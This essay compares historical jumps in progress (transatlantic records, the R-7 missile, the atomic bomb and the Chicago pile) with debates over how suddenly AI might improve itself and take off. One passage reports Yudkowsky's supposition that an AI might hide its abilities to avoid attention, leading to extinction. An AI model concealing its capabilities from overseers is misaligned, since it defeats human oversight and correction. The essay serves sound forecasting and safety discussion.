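An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile has to be fast, because it burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown ball. The missile's range depends on its speed when the engine stops.

We can work out the necessary speed by ignoring the air and treating the Earth as flat. A missile that leaves the ground at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees has an upward speed of v/√2 and the same speed horizontally. Gravity takes v/(√2 × g) seconds to stop the climb, where g is 9.8 m/s², and the fall takes just as long. Multiplying the total time by the horizontal speed gives the range, *R*:

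R = v²/g, so v = √(g × R)

For a short Atlantic crossing of about 2,600 kilometres, this gives a launch speed of about 5 km/s. The horizontal part is about 3.6 km/s, or 6,900 knots, 24 times the speed of the Constellation. Allowing for the curve of the Earth lowers the launch speed to about 4.6 km/s and the average ground speed to about 6,200 knots, which doesn't change the conclusion. A missile on a steeper path would cross more slowly but need an even faster launch, so engineers whose rocket can barely reach the other side have to fire it near the most efficient angle.

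A missile that could cross at all therefore had to break the record by a huge margin, so the R-7 was a large jump even though AI Impacts is not sure how fast it was. The Soviet Union first tested it successfully in August 1957. AI Impacts thinks it averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely about 10,000. For the jump to equal less than a hundred years of progress, the missile would have had to travel horizontally at less than 2,314 knots, and the formula shows that at such a speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. On the trend that AI Impacts uses, even the minimum of 6,900 knots would be well over 300 years ahead.

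Grace adds that the jump depended on how slow aeroplanes were, as well as on the speed a missile needs, which is fixed by physics. If engineers had built much faster aeroplanes earlier, or transatlantic rockets much later, the R-7 might have matched the existing record instead of breaking it. A large jump was unavoidable only because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and because a missile needed to fly far faster than any aeroplane to cross the Atlantic.

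### Who could have seen it coming

The R-7 would have surprised anyone who watched only the record for crossing the Atlantic, but Grace points out that someone who watched rockets could have predicted it. Anyone with the formula and a map could have calculated the approximate size of the jump before large rockets existed, and would have needed a trend only to predict its date.

The formula gives a launch speed of 1.7 km/s for the V-2, which had a range of about 300 kilometres in 1944, and 3.4 km/s for the Soviet R-5 of 1953, which could fly about 1,200 kilometres. If the speed had kept doubling every nine years, it would have reached 5 km/s in about 1958, a year after the R-7 flew. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and few people could have done this calculation at the time because the Soviet Union did not publish its missile ranges. But the method would have worked, and it required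 no guess about whether technologies usually improve gradually or suddenly.

The same method would have been less precise for the flight of 1919. An observer could have predicted that the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic would be much faster than the liners if aeroplane speeds kept rising, but the size of the jump depended on when aeroplanes could fly far enough to cross. The formula for missiles links range and speed, whereas an aeroplane's designer can trade one for the other.

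### Do weak versions come first?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in written chats over several days about whether AI will have sudden effects. Yudkowsky began by commenting on *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano published in 2018. Their positions are closer than their tone suggests. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

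Christiano argues that rough versions of a technology usually come before good ones. If many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will produce that version first. He expects the same of AI, with the rough version arriving years before the good one.

Yudkowsky replied that such statements are often true but irrelevant. He said the Wrights built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Somebody could also have found a nuclear reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction, but only about an hour before the first one that did. The reaction dies out below a certain point and grows just above it, so a tiny change in the reactor makes an enormous difference to its output.

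His description of the Flyer is fair for powered flight, but it leaves out how much gliders could already do. An engine with 80% of the thrust needed for level flight turns a steep glide into a shallow one. With a little more thrust, the machine stops sinking. An engineer measuring the rate of descent would see steady progress, while a spectator checking whether the machine could fly would see a sudden change. Yudkowsky argues that the second measure often matters more. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, changes society completely.

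Christiano answered that people had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, and that flying became more like an industry as they did so. He thought this was closely related to why so few people had worked on the Flyer. The first machine was worth little, so it attracted little money. By the time aeroplanes were worth a great deal, many companies were competing to improve them, and none could easily get far ahead. He expected AI to follow the same course, and thought even the atomic bomb was less extreme than what Yudkowsky predicted.

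Rob Bensinger then asked what the Wrights had that others lacked. Perhaps they knew a secret, or perhaps everyone knew roughly where to look but also knew that success wouldn't make them rich. Christiano granted that the brothers knew some things others didn't, but said that it generally takes a lot more work to make an idea valuable and that large returns usually attract more people. The history of the aeroplane supports him on both points, since it took sixteen years of improvement and a world war to get from the Flyer to an aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic. That history doesn't show whether the first AGI will be as feeble as the first aeroplane, and Yudkowsky disagrees with Christiano on that point.

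Yudkowsky's main evidence that it won't be comes from evolution. Like Byrnes, he stresses that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having very similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to produce good engineers, so it could leave easy improvements unused for millions of years. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make useful systems and will not overlook such improvements for long. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. He found Christiano's reply convincing enough to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight.

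Yudkowsky did not. He thinks the example proves that a small change in design *can* produce many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. But his conclusion follows only if AI developers also miss such a change until their systems are otherwise very advanced. Neither man had direct evidence about this.

They also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Christiano expected systems that are mediocre at this to come before systems that are great at it. If one system could make itself overwhelmingly powerful in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and it would have got there first. Yudkowsky accepted that order but thought the mediocre system might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

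### What each side would count as evidence

As a test, Christiano predicted that world output will double within four years, and only later within one. Output now grows by 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano would be wrong if the economy went straight from ordinary growth to a doubling in one year.

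Yudkowsky was happy to take the other side, but he did not think output was a good measure of AI's power. Governments may take years to approve a technology that already works, so self-driving cars could be ready long before they affect the economy. An AI might also hide its abilities to avoid attention. In either case, growth could look normal until a system appeared that didn't need anyone's permission. He expected ordinary growth followed by human extinction, in which case he could not collect on a bet.

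Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore looked for earlier signs. Christiano would count it as evidence for his view if AI became steadily more useful in many industries, earned more each year and drew in more investment before it became dangerous. For Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, he suggested that revenue might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. He also expected AI to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. Yudkowsky said that a year of 10% world growth, clearly due to AI, would sound much more like what Christiano's view predicted.

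Yudkowsky's own predictions were less specific. He would bet on sudden increases in income sooner in a lightly regulated field such as coding, but he would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or if most programmers had adopted it within two. Christiano objected that a theory compatible with all of this shouldn't get credit when something surprising happens. His objection is reasonable, because a forecast of a jump at the end is hard to test beforehand. For the same reason, each year of gradual progress is only weak evidence against that forecast.

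Yudkowsky relied most on the examples of AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. *The Problem*, a later statement of the sudden-jump view, says that in both board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before it far surpassed them. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 that Go had attracted little investment before DeepMind took it up, so a big company could advance quickly. He estimated that the later program AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. His point about investment is the same as Martin's low-effort explanation, and it would not apply to a task on which many companies already spend billions.

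Alexander calls this exchange of examples "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another analogy. The Wright brothers are an unusual example because both sides can use them. Yudkowsky can cite the day the Flyer flew, and Christiano can cite the sixteen years that followed.

### Where AI could have such a threshold

A driverless car needs a certain level of reliability, much as an aeroplane needs a certain range to cross the Atlantic. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs somebody at the wheel, so its owner saves no wages. Yudkowsky called such a car economically almost worthless. Suppose a company can remove the driver once the car goes a million kilometres between serious failures. If that distance starts at one kilometre and doubles every year, reaching a million takes twenty years. After nineteen years the car can go about half a million kilometres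 between failures and there are still no trips without a driver, but a year later there may be thousands a day.

Driverless cars face a lower threshold on easy roads. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, well before it opened in more difficult cities. Yudkowsky himself suggested building new cities where only automated cars used the roads. Where such niches exist, a technology can enter the record gradually. Crossing half the Atlantic is no use, so the record for crossing it had no such niche.

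AI research could have a threshold with larger consequences. Suppose AI can do some share of the work 100 times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the AI's share is 90%, measured by the time people used to spend on it, the whole process runs about 9 times as fast as before. At 99% it runs about 50 times as fast, and at 100% it runs 100 times as fast. Automating the last 1% only doubles the speed, which fits Christiano's expectation that people will matter little by then.

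If AI instead does 99% of the work 10,000 times as fast as people, the whole process runs only about 99 times as fast, because people still do the other 1%. When AI takes over that 1% too, the process speeds up about another hundredfold. This resembles the Atlantic crossing of 1919, with the share of work AI can do playing the role of aircraft range. The size of the jump depends on how fast AI already is at the rest of the work, which researchers can measure before AI takes over the last 1%.

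## From gunpowder to the atomic bomb

The transatlantic records jumped in 1919 and 1957 because a vehicle's range passed a threshold. The atomic bomb also has a threshold, the amount of uranium or plutonium needed to sustain a chain reaction. But the chain reaction does little to explain why the bomb's power was so far above the old trend, although people who expect a sudden change from AI often mention the two together.

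### A thousand years of chemical explosives

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of that explosive. TNT therefore has a value of 1. Black powder has a value of about 0.5, so it takes about two kilograms of powder to do the work of one kilogram of TNT.

An explosive needs fuel and oxygen. In black powder, the fuel (charcoal and sulphur) and the source of oxygen (saltpetre) are in separate grains, and the reaction has to spread from grain to grain. Nineteenth-century chemists learned to combine fuel and oxygen in a single molecule, which reacts far faster. The table gives approximate values.

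| Explosive | First made | Relative effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Black powder | 9th century | 0.5 |
| Nitroglycerin | 1847 | 1.5 |
| TNT | 1863 | 1 |
| RDX | 1898 | 1.6 |
| Hexanitrobenzene | about 1942 | 1.8 |
| Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb | 1945 | 4,500 |

TNT was less powerful than nitroglycerin, but armies preferred it because they could safely melt it and pour it into shells. RDX came into wide use only in the Second World War. According to Grace, chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 times the power of an equal weight of TNT in a thousand years.

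Fat Man weighed 4.67 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, which made it about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of earlier progress. The table gives roughly the same figure. Effectiveness relative to TNT rose from 0.5 in about 800 to 1.8 in 1942, doubling every 620 years or so. Fat Man was 2,500 times as effective as the best chemical explosive, which is a little over eleven doublings, or about 7,000 years at that rate.

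Unlike the figures for the *Great Eastern*, the finding of a large jump here does not depend on which curve is chosen. A straight line through the same two points would make the jump nearly four million years, and every trend that AI Impacts tried gives more than three thousand. Missing records would also make little difference, because the early explosives all have similar scores. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's advantage, since its weight includes the casing and other components, while the chemical figures cover only the explosive.

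Progress did not return to its old pace afterwards. By 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as effective as TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). That is another ten doublings in fifteen years, mostly because of the hydrogen bomb.

### Why chemistry could not get there

A molecule of TNT and an atom of uranium-235 weigh almost the same, 227 and 235 atomic mass units. The molecule releases about 11 electronvolts of energy when it explodes, while the atom releases about 200 million when it splits.

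Both figures follow roughly from the energy between two electric charges:

energy in electronvolts = 1.44 × first charge × second charge ÷ distance in nanometres

A chemical reaction rearranges the outer electrons of atoms. These are single charges about 0.15 nanometres apart, so their electrostatic energy is about 10 electronvolts. A uranium nucleus has 92 protons and splits into two pieces with about 46 each. At the moment of splitting, the centres of the pieces are about ten thousand times closer together than the charges in a molecule, and the product of their charges is 2,116 instead of 1. This gives an electrostatic energy of about 200 million electronvolts, which drives the pieces apart.

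Many protons can sit close together in a nucleus only because the strong nuclear force holds them there. This force acts over very short distances, and chemical reactions don't involve it. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the bomb was so far ahead of earlier explosives because of the difference between the strong force and the electromagnetic force, which governs chemical reactions. In a table of energy sources that Grace reproduces, the best chemical fuel is hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram. The weakest nuclear source, the decay of tritium, holds four thousand times as much.

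Hydrogen's energy per kilogram overstates what a chemical explosive can deliver, because a fuel can take oxygen from the air and an explosive has to carry its own. A kilogram of hydrogen burns with eight kilograms of oxygen, so the mixture holds only about 16 megajoules per kilogram, three or four times as much as TNT. Nobody has found a stable combination that holds ten times as much as TNT. Chemical explosives had a limit as definite as the one on powder guns, and by 1940 they were already close to it.

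The first atomic bombs, by contrast, released far less energy per kilogram than fission allows. Splitting one kilogram of uranium or plutonium completely releases as much energy as 18,000 or 19,000 tonnes of TNT. Nearly all of Fat Man's energy therefore came from little more than one kilogram of plutonium, about 0.02% of the bomb's weight. Even so, the bomb released 2,500 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosive.

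### The chain reaction

A neutron, one of the uncharged particles in a nucleus, can split a uranium atom. The atom then releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape from the material, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest split further atoms. The average number of neutrons from one splitting that go on to cause another is the multiplication factor, *k*. If a reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, the number after *n* generations is:

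N = N₀ × kⁿ

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 500 generations, there are about 7 left if *k* is 0.99, but about 145,000 if *k* is 1.01. A 2% increase in *k* therefore turns a reaction that is dying out into one that keeps growing.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, a layered pile of graphite and uranium, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how they started it on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, his team drew out a control rod, a wooden strip covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium, in small steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would not level off. The pile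 reached a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

The levelling off earlier in the day matters to the argument about AI. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and a pile below the threshold multiplies them. Each neutron leads on average to *k* more, which lead to *k*² more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). The pile therefore doubles the supply of neutrons when *k* is 0.5, multiplies it by ten at 0.9 and by a hundred at 0.99. People with a neutron counter could watch the pile approach the threshold for weeks.

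Passing the threshold also doesn't determine how fast the reaction grows. At a *k* of 1.0006, one doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Most neutrons in a pile like Fermi's cause the next splitting within about a thousandth of a second, and if all of them did, the doubling time would be a second or two. But less than 1% of them appear seconds later, or even a minute later, and a pile so close to the threshold can't grow without them. These late neutrons stretched the doubling time to two minutes, which gave Fermi time to put the rod back. In a bomb, *k* is around 2 and a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second. Eighty-one doublings are enough to split a kilogram of material, so the reaction is over in less than a millionth of a second.

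### Under seven years

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. The main steps from there to the bomb were:

1. In early 1939, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as the splitting of the nucleus, and other laboratories soon confirmed it.
2. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible new type of bomb.
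3. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Britain that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 might be enough for one. The true amount was many times larger, but their estimate persuaded officials that a bomb was practical.
4. In 1942, the US Army took charge of the work, which became the Manhattan Project, and Fermi's pile ran that December.
5. On 16 July 1945, the project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and Fat Man on Nagasaki three days later.

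Some of the best-informed people had dismissed the idea of atomic power or an atomic bomb. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who hoped for power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction that same year, though he didn't know which element would sustain one. Niels Bohr doubted in 1939 that anybody could separate enough uranium-235 without turning a whole country into a factory. Admiral William Leahy, who said he spoke as an expert in explosives, told President Truman in 1945 that the bomb would never go off.

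His expertise was in chemical explosives, and their history gave no sign that an atomic bomb was coming. Physicists were only slightly better placed, since most of them began to think a bomb plausible around 1939. Forecasters of the R-7 could have used a formula known for centuries, whereas the fact needed to predict the bomb was less than seven years old when the bomb was built.

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at the time, which Grace converts to $23 billion in 2018 dollars. About 90% of it went to building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace compares the total, which was spent over several years, to about 1% of American output in 1943, and notes that around half of it went to enriching uranium by several methods at once. The government funded them in parallel because it did not know which would work and didn't want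 to wait to find out.

### Could there have been a feeble atomic bomb?

Technology based on a new principle is often only slightly better than what it replaces at first. In Grace's example, the first turbojet cars to beat ordinary ones were only slightly faster, but turbojet cars then improved at a faster rate. By contrast, Grace argues that it was practically impossible to make an atomic bomb that was hardly better than TNT, because too little fissile material, or material too loosely held together, produces no nuclear explosion at all.

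A commenter on the essay objected that small nuclear explosions are possible. A bomb made with poorly suited plutonium can blow itself apart early and release much less energy than it should, and the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon that a few soldiers could carry, had a yield of only about 10 tonnes of TNT. The objection is fair for total power, but the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Making such a weapon first would also have saved little, because the expensive part was the fissile material, and a weak bomb still needs a good deal of it.

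Sammy Martin gives a different reason for the jump in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which is that a fission bomb needs many breakthroughs at once. He says that without Monte Carlo algorithms to simulate the implosion, the Manhattan Project would have had some mostly useless metal. This example doesn't work well, because Stanislaw Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method only in 1946 and the Hiroshima bomb had no implosion. That bomb fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel, a design its makers were confident enough not to test. The gap between chemical and nuclear energy explains the jump better than the number of breakthroughs does.

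### Explosive power per dollar

For an air force that wants to destroy things cheaply, an explosive's cost matters at least as much as its weight. AI Impacts found no clear jump in cost-effectiveness in 1945. The table gives its estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,400 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of one more | $16,800 |
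| Early atomic bombs, with a share of the whole project | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The third figure comes from an anecdote. Before the flight to Nagasaki, Admiral William Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, what the bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. The fourth is $20 billion divided by the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. The conventional prices are from a 1920 congressional document and leave out the casing, the fuse and the labour, so ordinary bombs cost more than the table suggests. AI Impacts calls its evidence weak, and it could not measure a jump without a longer series of prices. Still, the atomic bomb was thousands of times lighter than conventional explosives of the same power. For it to have been thousands of times cheaper too, these figures would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands.

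The cost of delivery may have changed more suddenly. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that one aeroplane could carry an atomic bomb, whereas delivering the same energy in small bombs took many planes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs. The firebombing of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, the most destructive conventional raid on a Japanese city, illustrates the difference. The figures are approximate, and estimates of the dead vary widely.

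| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers that attacked | 279 | 1, with 2 observation planes |
| Weight of bombs | 1,700 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes |
| Area destroyed | 41 km² | 12 km² |
| People killed | about 100,000 | 70,000 or more at once, perhaps 140,000 by the end of the year |

A raid on Tokyo destroyed more than three times as much ground as the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima five months later, so a record of the area destroyed in one raid would show no jump at Hiroshima. The area destroyed per attacking bomber, however, was about eighty times as large at Hiroshima as at Tokyo. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 bombers with about 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. That is about a seventh of the atomic bomb's yield, which was equivalent to 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Smaller bombs can do the same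 damage with less explosive because a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on the centre. The area an explosion destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 15,000 tonnes in one place flattens about as much as 600 well-spaced bombs of one tonne each.

Grace considered whether the cost figures support a general theory of gradual progress. Suppose that many possible projects become a little cheaper every year, and that people carry out each one as soon as it is worth its price. A new technology could then bring a sudden jump in power, but not in value for money. The atomic bomb appears to fit this theory, since it was both immensely powerful and immensely expensive. But according to Grace, nobody had considered the project earlier and rejected it as too expensive. Governments began to spend almost as soon as they took the possibility seriously. The bomb is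 less of a problem for a second explanation, that people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most and so find many small improvements.

### The chain reaction as a model of AI

Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a nuclear reaction, which he repeated in the 2021 debate with Christiano, refers to the Chicago pile. Grace explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this is unrelated to the 7,000 years of progress in explosives. A pile of uranium goes from inert to violently active when *k* passes 1, and would do so even if atomic bombs had been no stronger than gunpowder. Gunpowder also burns in a chain reaction, with each grain lighting the next. And if bombs had somehow improved smoothly from the discovery of fission until 1945, explosives would still have gained about a thousand years of progress in each of those years. Grace sees no obvious counterpart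 in AI to the move from chemical to nuclear energy.

In this comparison, the neutrons stand for improvements. An AI that can do AI research improves its own design, the better design finds further improvements, and so on. Yudkowsky warns that anyone expecting the 57th layer to behave much like the 56th would have been badly wrong, because a *k* of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006 lead to completely different results. In another 2008 passage, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argued that such a loop should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a runaway increase. Smooth, moderate growth would require an exactly balanced law of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely.

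Yudkowsky called the analogy between a nuclear pile and a self-improving AI inexact. A pile repeats the same reaction, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement twice to the same line of code, so every step needs a new idea. He suggested looking at the process as a whole and asking what the AI's average multiplication factor is. One commenter replied that the story favoured whoever had a tested theory, since Fermi could say in advance which layer would make the pile critical and Yudkowsky could make no comparable prediction about AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) still treats the returns on reinvested thinking as an open question.

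Martin answers, as Christiano did in the 2021 debate, that weaker self-improvement will come first. Progress would then accelerate long before AI reached the human level, and for a given difficulty of the problem, AI would also reach that level sooner. A jump would require a separate reason why a slightly weaker system could not improve itself at all. Martin writes in his essay that the old argument shows only that progress must be very fast once AI is better than people at everything relevant, and leaves open what happens before that.

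The Chicago pile supports Martin more than one might expect. Even when *k* was below 1, the pile multiplied the neutrons it received, and it multiplied them more as *k* rose. Human researchers with AI assistants resemble a pile with an outside supply of neutrons. But the pile also supports Yudkowsky, because it no longer needs the outside supply once *k* reaches 1. Whether AI has passed a comparable point, or could, is partly a matter of measurement.

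### Measuring the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. They follow one improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of the three links gives the strength of the loop:

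loop strength = effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research × effect of research on algorithms

If a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to more than another 1% improvement, the loop strength exceeds 1 and the acceleration sustains itself. Loop strength is the closest analogue in AI to *k*.

Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many tests. Past data suggest that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency (the ability to get the same result with less computing) adds about 0.065 points. Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both about tripled each year, so a 1% increase in research is assumed to raise efficiency by 1%. The loop then passes 1 if each extra point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive, since 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

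The available evidence suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the company's model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that a recent Claude model had made them about four times as productive. If their estimate is right, productivity rose by about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of between 0.5 and 0.6. By the formula for a pile below the threshold, this loop would roughly double the long-run effect of people and computers, but it would not run without them.

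That estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. They also cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would put the loop strength below 0.3. But by one estimate in their paper, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure raises the loop strength to about 1.2, above the threshold. Research inputs have probably also grown faster lately, which would lower it again. The calculation shows how one could find AI's *k*, but the result is not yet precise enough to tell whether *k* is above or below 1.

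They also believe that the effect of capability on research is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The loop could therefore be much stronger today than its average since early 2025.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI progress would continue even below its threshold, whereas neutrons die out when *k* is below 1. In a simple version of the model, the yearly improvement in algorithms is proportional to their current efficiency raised to some power, and the threshold is a power of 1. If efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, then with a power of 0.5 it is 36 times as high after ten years and still rising, though its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With a power of 1, it is 22,000 times as high after ten years. With a power of 1.5, the model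 gives infinite efficiency after two years, by which point it no longer describes anything real.

Splitting one atom in the pile also left nearly all the uranium unchanged, so *k* stayed at the value Fermi had set with the control rod. In AI, each improvement changes the loop, because it may make the next system a better researcher and also uses up one of the easier ideas. Cunningham and colleagues therefore dispute the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. Even if AI does all the research, progress can slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

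Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period above the threshold that ends when the unimproved process becomes the bottleneck. Experiments could be such a bottleneck, because even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs.

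*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) extends the comparison with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the feedback from each improvement with the rate at which research gets harder. As with a *k* of 1.0006, growth just above the threshold is slow at first and hard to tell from ordinary progress. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold if people spend more. A graph of test scores therefore can't show when a system has passed the threshold.

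Delay limits the speed here, as it did in Chicago. If each improvement takes half a year to reach the next system and comes back one and a half times as large, its effects double no faster than about every ten months, however fast the rest of the research goes. A fast explosion needs short development cycles as well as a loop strength above 1. Burtsev also finds that several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other. Equal gains at both then produce gains 1.1 times as large at each. The Hiroshima bomb worked on the same principle, combining two pieces of uranium that were each too small to sustain a chain reaction.

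By the two-part test for analogies, the bomb's leap over TNT gives no reason to expect a leap in AI. The bomb's leap came from an energy source millions of times richer, with nothing in between, and nobody has identified anything similar for intelligence. Steven Byrnes's undiscovered brain algorithm would come closest, if it exists. The Chicago pile is a better analogy because its output caused more output by returning as input, as now happens to some degree in AI research. But the pile's outcome also required a loop strength above 1, and nobody has shown that AI research has reached that strength or that it would last.

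Fermi could predict the threshold because his team measured the pile as it grew. The corresponding measurements for AI would have to come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

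## Warnings about explosives before anyone knew of fission

Physicists learned of fission less than seven years before the first atomic bomb exploded. Anyone who feared city-destroying explosives before that discovery couldn't have known how they would work. People who argue about AI have imagined two debates about such early warnings. The first, set in Constantinople in 1400, is an argument that very early warnings are useless. The second, set in the late nineteenth century, is about whether anyone could have had good reason to expect a jump in explosives before nuclear physics existed.

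### The Gunpowder Safety Committee

In 2021, Scott Alexander criticised an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thought people should worry about the harms of present-day AI instead of a future superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* collects readers' replies and Alexander's answers. In one reply, a reader called Dionysus describes a military engineer in Constantinople who has seen gunpowder weapons become more powerful, reliable and portable over two centuries. The engineer warns the citizens that such weapons will soon be able to blow up a whole city and could end civilisation, and he calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee.

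Dionysus grants that the engineer is partly right, because nuclear weapons can destroy cities. But the committee could have done nothing about them. Nobody had discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was, and a rocket that could carry tonnes across the world was a fantasy. A more practical engineer tells the alarmed one to think about cannon. He says that cannon can already break all but the strongest city walls, and that the Ottomans may soon have one that can break Constantinople's.

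Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A long trend can point to a real danger without showing how or when it will arise.
2. Nobody can prepare usefully for a danger without knowing those things.
3. People who fear superintelligent AI know as little about it as the alarmed engineer knew about nuclear weapons.
4. Their preparations are therefore useless, and they should work on nearer dangers.

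Dionysus is too generous when he says the alarmed engineer extrapolated with some accuracy. The engineer had watched guns improve, but the energy in a kilogram of powder had hardly changed. At that rate, explosives would not have matched the Nagasaki bomb until around the year 9000. An explosion that large would have taken about 42,000 tonnes of black powder. The engineer's conclusion was true, but his evidence barely supported it, so his case doesn't show that trends are a good way to foresee distant dangers.

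The practical engineer was also forecasting. In 1400 he was warning about guns that nobody had yet built and a siege half a century away, in which Ottoman cannon battered the walls of Constantinople for weeks before the Ottomans took the city in 1453. He could do so because he understood how a cannonball breaks a wall, knew who was likely to attack, and could think of remedies such as thicker walls.

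Another reader, Deiseach, imagines a Stone Age man who has piled up some rocks and then sees a vision of the Burj Dubai skyscraper (now the Burj Khalifa). The man thinks he needs many more rocks, but Deiseach says he needs metallurgy, strong steel, algebra and a theory of mechanics, and that piling up rocks will teach him almost nothing about these. Rodney Brooks makes much the same point using the example of aeroplanes and the Moon.

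Deiseach is right about slender towers, but not because rock is too weak to carry the weight. A stone column can rise until its own weight crushes the bottom:

greatest height = crushing strength ÷ (density × gravity)

Granite has a crushing strength of about 150 million pascals and a density of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, so the limit is about 5.7 kilometres, nearly seven times the height of the skyscraper. A thin tower of loose stones would fall well before that height, because wind bends a tower and stretches one side, which pulls loose stones apart but not steel bars. If the man only wanted height, a wide enough heap of rocks would do, since mountains are taller than any skyscraper. Whether he needs a new method depends on what he wants to build.

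### The Sun as evidence

*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, opens with two researchers in the late nineteenth century discussing the danger from future explosives. In a short version of the debate, set in 1870, a gradualist says that explosives have already had their great leap, with black powder, dynamite and fuses. He expects only small steps now that many people are improving them in many ways. A catastrophist replies that the Sun must run on something far more powerful than any explosive, and that people may one day learn to use it.

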